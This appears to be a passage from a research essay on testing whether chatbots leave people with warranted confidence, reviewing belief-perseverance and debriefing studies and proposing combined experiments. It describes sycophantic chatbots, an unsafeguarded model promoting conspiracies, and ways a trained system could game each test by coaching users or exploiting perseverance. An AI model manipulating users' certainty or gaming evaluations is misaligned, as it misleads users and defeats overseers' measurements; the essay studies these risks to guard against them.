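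The more important finding, that explaining a policy makes people's positions on it less extreme, did not replicate. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) report three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again felt they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also failed to reproduce the original effect. According to the replication database FORRT, they found that people who set out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions.

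These studies measured how extreme people's positions were, not how certain people were of them, so some participants may have kept their position but become less sure of it. Still, the replications show that people can recognise a gap in their understanding without changing their opinion.

Asking people for reasons may also strengthen the view researchers are trying to test. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed the earlier finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. Researchers should therefore measure certainty before asking for an explanation.

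#### A fall that may have little to do with the topic

Even the fall in felt understanding is hard to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people rate their understanding of six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table shows how far average ratings fell on a seven-point scale.

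| What people did between the two ratings | Six mechanical devices | Devices, natural events and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the item they then rated | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Explained a different item | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Copied out the description | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain a zip also made people less confident that they understood helicopters. People who only copied text lowered their ratings too, by about half as much as those who explained a device. In the third experiment, explaining an item lowered its rating by only 0.06 points more than copying did. More people also seem to have dropped out of the explanation groups, so those who remained may have been unusually reflective.

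*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people asked whether they know how a device works may think only of how to use it. Asking explicitly about the mechanism lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, so researchers can't compare two ratings unless the questions match.

Marking the explanation itself is probably better. Graders who don't know the student's opinion could check whether she plausibly explains how the exam would lead to each effect she predicts. They could then ask her about an unfamiliar case, such as what would happen if students could retake the exam for free. She should also explain how the exam might do some good, since a chatbot could easily coach her in a polished account of one side.

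Researchers should give this test some time after the conversation, with the chatbot closed, because a good score during the conversation may reflect the chatbot's help. People can mistake access to information for knowledge, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that they may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI made people believe fewer false claims but gave them no lasting skill at spotting such claims on their own.

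### Telling people that the cue was false

A disclosure test measures whether people stay as sure after learning that a consensus was invented or that the attack they withstood was weak. Suppose a student's certainty rises from 5.0 to 6.2 on a nine-point scale after she reads a false poll, then falls to 5.3 when she learns the poll was false. She loses 0.9 of the 1.2 points she gained, or 75%.

But certainty might have fallen somewhat without the disclosure, much as ratings of understanding fell among people who only copied text. Researchers therefore need a group that rates its certainty again without learning anything new. If people in that group lose 0.2 points, the disclosure accounts for a loss of only 0.7 points, or 58% of the gain.

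A large fall in certainty is good evidence that it rested on the cue. Continued certainty is harder to interpret, because beliefs often outlast the evidence that produced them.

#### Belief perseverance

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters later admitted that they had decided these results at random, but the students' opinions of their own ability still reflected the false results. In the second experiment, so did the opinions of observers who had watched the students and heard the admission.

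The experimenters also tried what they called process debriefing, explaining to the students how such impressions can survive after people learn that the evidence was false. This generally removed the students' mistaken impressions of themselves.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), people kept a belief they had formed from just two invented cases. Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. In the second experiment, some students wrote an explanation of the pattern before learning that the researchers had made up both cases.

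The students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. A positive number in the table means they expected good firefighters to take more risks than bad ones.

| What happened after reading the cases | Cases linking success to risk | Cases linking success to caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Debriefing only | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
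| Wrote an explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Among students who had not written an explanation, the gap after debriefing was 45% as large as it was without debriefing, compared with 84% among those who had. These percentages are rough because each average comes from only 10 students. The study also had no group that wrote an explanation and received no debriefing, so writing may have strengthened the belief before debriefing as well as helping it survive.

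Anderson and colleagues give two reasons why keeping some of the belief could be reasonable. An invented case may lead someone to notice a real mechanism, or remind her of real evidence that she had overlooked. But students who had read opposite cases ended up with opposite beliefs, and the two groups can't both have been right about firefighters. So certainty that remains after someone learns the case was invented may be unwarranted, even if she can now give a reason for it.

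#### When debriefing works

Later studies suggest that the result depends heavily on how researchers correct the false information. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed students a video of a theft, then slipped false details into questions about it, such as calling a grey jacket red. After an ordinary debriefing, some students still gave the false details about a week later. In a second study with 439 people, a debriefing that named the false details eliminated the effect.

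Political claims seem harder to correct. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. After a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, although the difference between those two figures was not significant. A prompt fact-check, combined with a box that participants had to tick to acknowledge that the content was false, worked much better. Some participants may just have felt obliged to answer consistently with the box, and Clayton and colleagues say that researchers still need to check whether the changes were sincere and lasting.

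Other experiments found that most people do give up a false belief. In *Unringing the bell*, the share of participants who believed in a false memory fell from 52% to 6.8% after debriefing, and was 8% among those who answered three days later. In *Debriefing works*, belief in invented news stories was lower a week after a detailed debriefing. Researchers therefore have to check for perseverance rather than assume it explains every belief that survives.

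Disclosure can also overcorrect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation refuted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about 6 points lower than it had started.

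That was good for the participants, but it combined disclosure with new evidence against the theory. To measure the effect of disclosure alone, researchers would have to ask participants how certain they are after admitting the deception and before correcting the claims. They should then correct the claims straight away.

Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. This fall in confidence shows that flattery had supported it, but not that the lower level is right, since some of the work may have been good.

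A system trained to keep people certain after disclosure could exploit the firefighter result. It might show the student a false poll and then ask her to explain why so many people oppose the exam. When she learned the poll was false, she would still have her own explanation to rely on. Process debriefing might undo this, but a lecture on human error could make anyone less sure. Researchers should therefore give the same lecture to people who saw a genuine, informative poll and check that they lose less certainty.

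### Changing only the cue

In a randomised cue trial, everyone gets the same arguments, and a random half also gets a cue, such as a claim that most people agree. The difference in average certainty between the two halves is the cue's effect. Tormala and Petty's "strong" and "weak" labels worked this way. A fuller trial would also include people who get no arguments, as in this invented example on a nine-point scale.

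| | No cue | Claim that most people agree |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Arguments | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The arguments alone raise certainty by 0.6 points. People who get both the arguments and the cue gain 1.0 point, so the cue accounts for 0.4 points. A researcher who tested only the combination would have attributed the full 1.0-point gain to "the conversation".

#### Trials with chatbots

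Chatbot experiments rarely isolate a cue this cleanly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had the same instructions on tone and formatting, which rules out some explanations. But a chatbot that supports a user will naturally raise different considerations from one that challenges her. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the most agreeable chatbot was told to reinforce the user's beliefs and to look for reasons she might be right, so its arguments changed along with its approval.

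A milder version in the same study had instructions to sound reassuring and say little about its uncertainty. This version would be hard to treat as a pure cue, because an honest expression of doubt is evidence. A chatbot that leaves out the words "studies disagree about this" sounds more confident but also withholds a fact.

For a cleaner trial, researchers could save one chatbot reply and have a program add the sentence "Many people share your view" to half the copies. They would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. They should also ask people afterwards which arguments they remember, since the added sentence may change how closely people read the rest.

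#### When the cue is informative

The certainty people gain from learning that others agree with them can be warranted, because real agreement can be evidence. Researchers can account for this by telling some participants that five people reached the same conclusion independently, and others that four of the five copied the fifth. If certainty rises equally in both groups, the participants who heard about the copying have probably given the agreement too much weight.

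A cue trial can only test cues that researchers think of. A system trained so that one sentence about consensus has no effect might learn to suggest consensus in another way, such as by writing "as most teachers would recognise" in the middle of an argument. The trial also could not detect selective use of evidence, because both groups would receive the same one-sided facts.

### Giving people good and bad objections

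Another test checks whether a person's certainty responds to the quality of an argument. Researchers give each participant a new objection to her view, choosing at random between a sound one and an unsound one. They ask how certain she is before and after. The score is the average fall in certainty after a sound objection minus the average fall after an unsound one.

In this invented example, two groups of students oppose the exam. Both groups start equally certain, and an equal share of each gave the same answer in an earlier retest.

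| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty before the objection, out of 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Same answer a month later | 90% | 90% |
| Fall after a sound objection | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Fall after an unsound objection | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity to quality | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Students in Group A become much less sure after a good objection but hardly change after a bad one. Students in Group B barely respond to either. If 100 students in each group heard each kind of objection, and their changes in certainty had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for each sensitivity score would be about 0.4. Group A's score would clearly be above zero, while Group B's could easily be zero.

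The groups' equal starting certainty matters because people with more evidence should move less. Suppose a new objection is three times as likely to come up if a view is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule, someone who is 60% sure should fall to 33%, while someone who is 95% sure should fall only to 86%. Both divide their odds by three, but the first loses 27 percentage points and the second loses 9. Researchers who compare people with different starting points should therefore ask for probabilities and compare the change in odds.

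Group A's certainty could still be too high. A false poll might have raised it to 7.5 without making the students less willing to listen. Their score shows that good arguments still affect their confidence, but they may not have had good reasons for all of it.

#### People who already know the objection

Some students in Group B may have heard the sound objection before and already lowered their certainty, so they would be right not to lower it again. Others may have a good answer to it. Low sensitivity therefore suggests a problem only if the objection was new to the students and they can't answer it.

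Researchers can ask participants to list every objection they know, then give them one they didn't list. They can also ask participants to reply to that objection and have independent graders score the replies. New evidence would work even better, such as unpublished results from a university that has just introduced a similar exam, because no participant could have already considered it.

#### Who decides what is sound?

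Participants' ratings of arguments are a poor guide to whether the arguments are sound. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, people rated the strength of arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5, and of arguments against them at 3.84. An automated fact-check judged 26.5% of the checkable claims for the theories false, compared with 11.8% of those against. Yet conversations arguing for the theories raised belief by 13.6 points, similar to the 12.1 points by which conversations arguing against them lowered it.

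The participants often had no way of knowing which claims the AI had invented. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. People may have responded sensibly to the evidence they saw both with and without this instruction, and been wrong without it because some of that evidence was false.

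An unsound objection in this test should have a flaw that the participant can find. "The exam must be good because the university chose it" would qualify, and so would a comparison of two universities that ignores initial differences between their students. An invented statistic would not qualify, because a reasonable person might believe it. The sound and unsound objections should also be similar in length, tone and apparent expertise, or participants could pass by responding to style.

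Moral questions make this harder, since people who disagree about the answer may, for that reason, also disagree about whether an objection is sound. If a student thinks universities have no right to impose such an exam, she may be justified in staying just as confident after seeing evidence that it improves teaching. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the facts and logic her view depends on. For example, if she has said that one of her main reasons is that the exam would take up her last term, a sound objection might show that it would not.

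For the values themselves, researchers could ask a panel with people from both sides which objections are serious, and use only those that people on the participant's own side also consider serious. But a panel can share a blind spot, and requiring both sides to agree may exclude the objection that would expose it. Researchers should publish the objections and the panel's votes so that others can see how much the result depends on them.

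#### How a system could pass

A chatbot could coach its users to pass the test by teaching them to say they are less sure after hearing anything that sounds academic. It could also learn which objections researchers use, then teach users to concede those while keeping them away from better ones. Even without this coaching, a pass would show only how people respond when they hear a good objection. Outside the test, a chatbot could leave them just as sure as before by never mentioning one.

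Researchers can make coaching harder by using objections that the developers haven't seen. They can also test how students respond to arguments for their own views. If a student's confidence rises as much after an obviously bad argument as after a good one, she is not weighing their quality, even if she has learned to respond politely to objections.

### A proposed combination

The tests have different weaknesses, so a system that learned to pass one of them might still fail another.

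| Test | What it can show | Main weakness | How a system could pass without giving better reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retest | Whether people give the same answer later | Inflated views can last too | Add cues that make people slower to change their minds |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Needs questions with known answers | Teach accurate facts from only one side |
| Clarity and correctness scales | Which kind of certainty changed | Neither rating shows whether the change was warranted | Raise whichever rating the test ignores |
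| Knowledge and explanation | Whether people understand the issue | Felt understanding falls for unrelated reasons | Coach people in a polished explanation |
| Disclosure | Whether certainty depended on a false or weak cue | Beliefs can outlast their evidence | Have people build their own explanation before they learn the truth |
| Randomised cue trial | How much certainty a particular cue adds | Misses other cues and one-sided facts | Switch to a cue that the trial doesn't vary |
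| Sound and unsound objections | Whether certainty responds to the quality of arguments | People may know the objection already, and judges may disagree | Prepare people for the objections in the test |

Researchers could combine the tests in a single experiment, though nobody seems to have tried the whole of it. They would tell participants that four other chatbots agree, when all of them run on the same model. This cue is true but nearly worthless, and they would use it because it would be hard to justify leaving people with a false poll for a month.

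1. Participants give their view on a policy, rate their clarity and correctness, list the objections they know, and answer factual questions with a confidence rating for each.
2. Researchers randomly assign 800 people to read a fixed set of arguments from a chatbot, 800 to read the same arguments with the cue added, and 800 to read about something else. Everyone then repeats the ratings and answers new factual questions.
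3. A month later, without a chatbot, participants give their view and ratings again.
4. Researchers randomly divide each group into four. A quarter of the people just repeat their ratings after a short break. Another quarter first learn that the chatbots run on the same model, and the remaining two quarters hear either a sound or an unsound new objection.
5. Everyone explains the best case for each side, then receives a full account of the study and the strongest evidence the chatbot left out.

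The evidence of manufactured certainty would be clearest if people who saw the cue became surer than those who read only the arguments, knew no more, and lost the extra certainty when they learned that the chatbots shared a model. If they kept the extra certainty and hardly responded to sound objections, perseverance would be a likely explanation. A gain in certainty would look mostly warranted if it was the same size with and without the cue, came with better answers about the balance of the evidence, and shrank after a sound objection but not after an unsound one.

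With 800 people in each main group, the experiment could usually detect a cue effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. Each quarter would contain at most 200 people, so comparisons between quarters would reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a difference between the main groups in sensitivity to objections would require an even larger difference or more people.

Researchers should report each test's results separately, because an excellent retest score could hide a poor score for sensitivity to objections if the two were averaged. Developers who want to use some of these tests as training rewards should keep others out of training and have outsiders write new cues and objections for those. If a chatbot's scores improve only on the tests used in training, it has probably not learned to give people better reasons.
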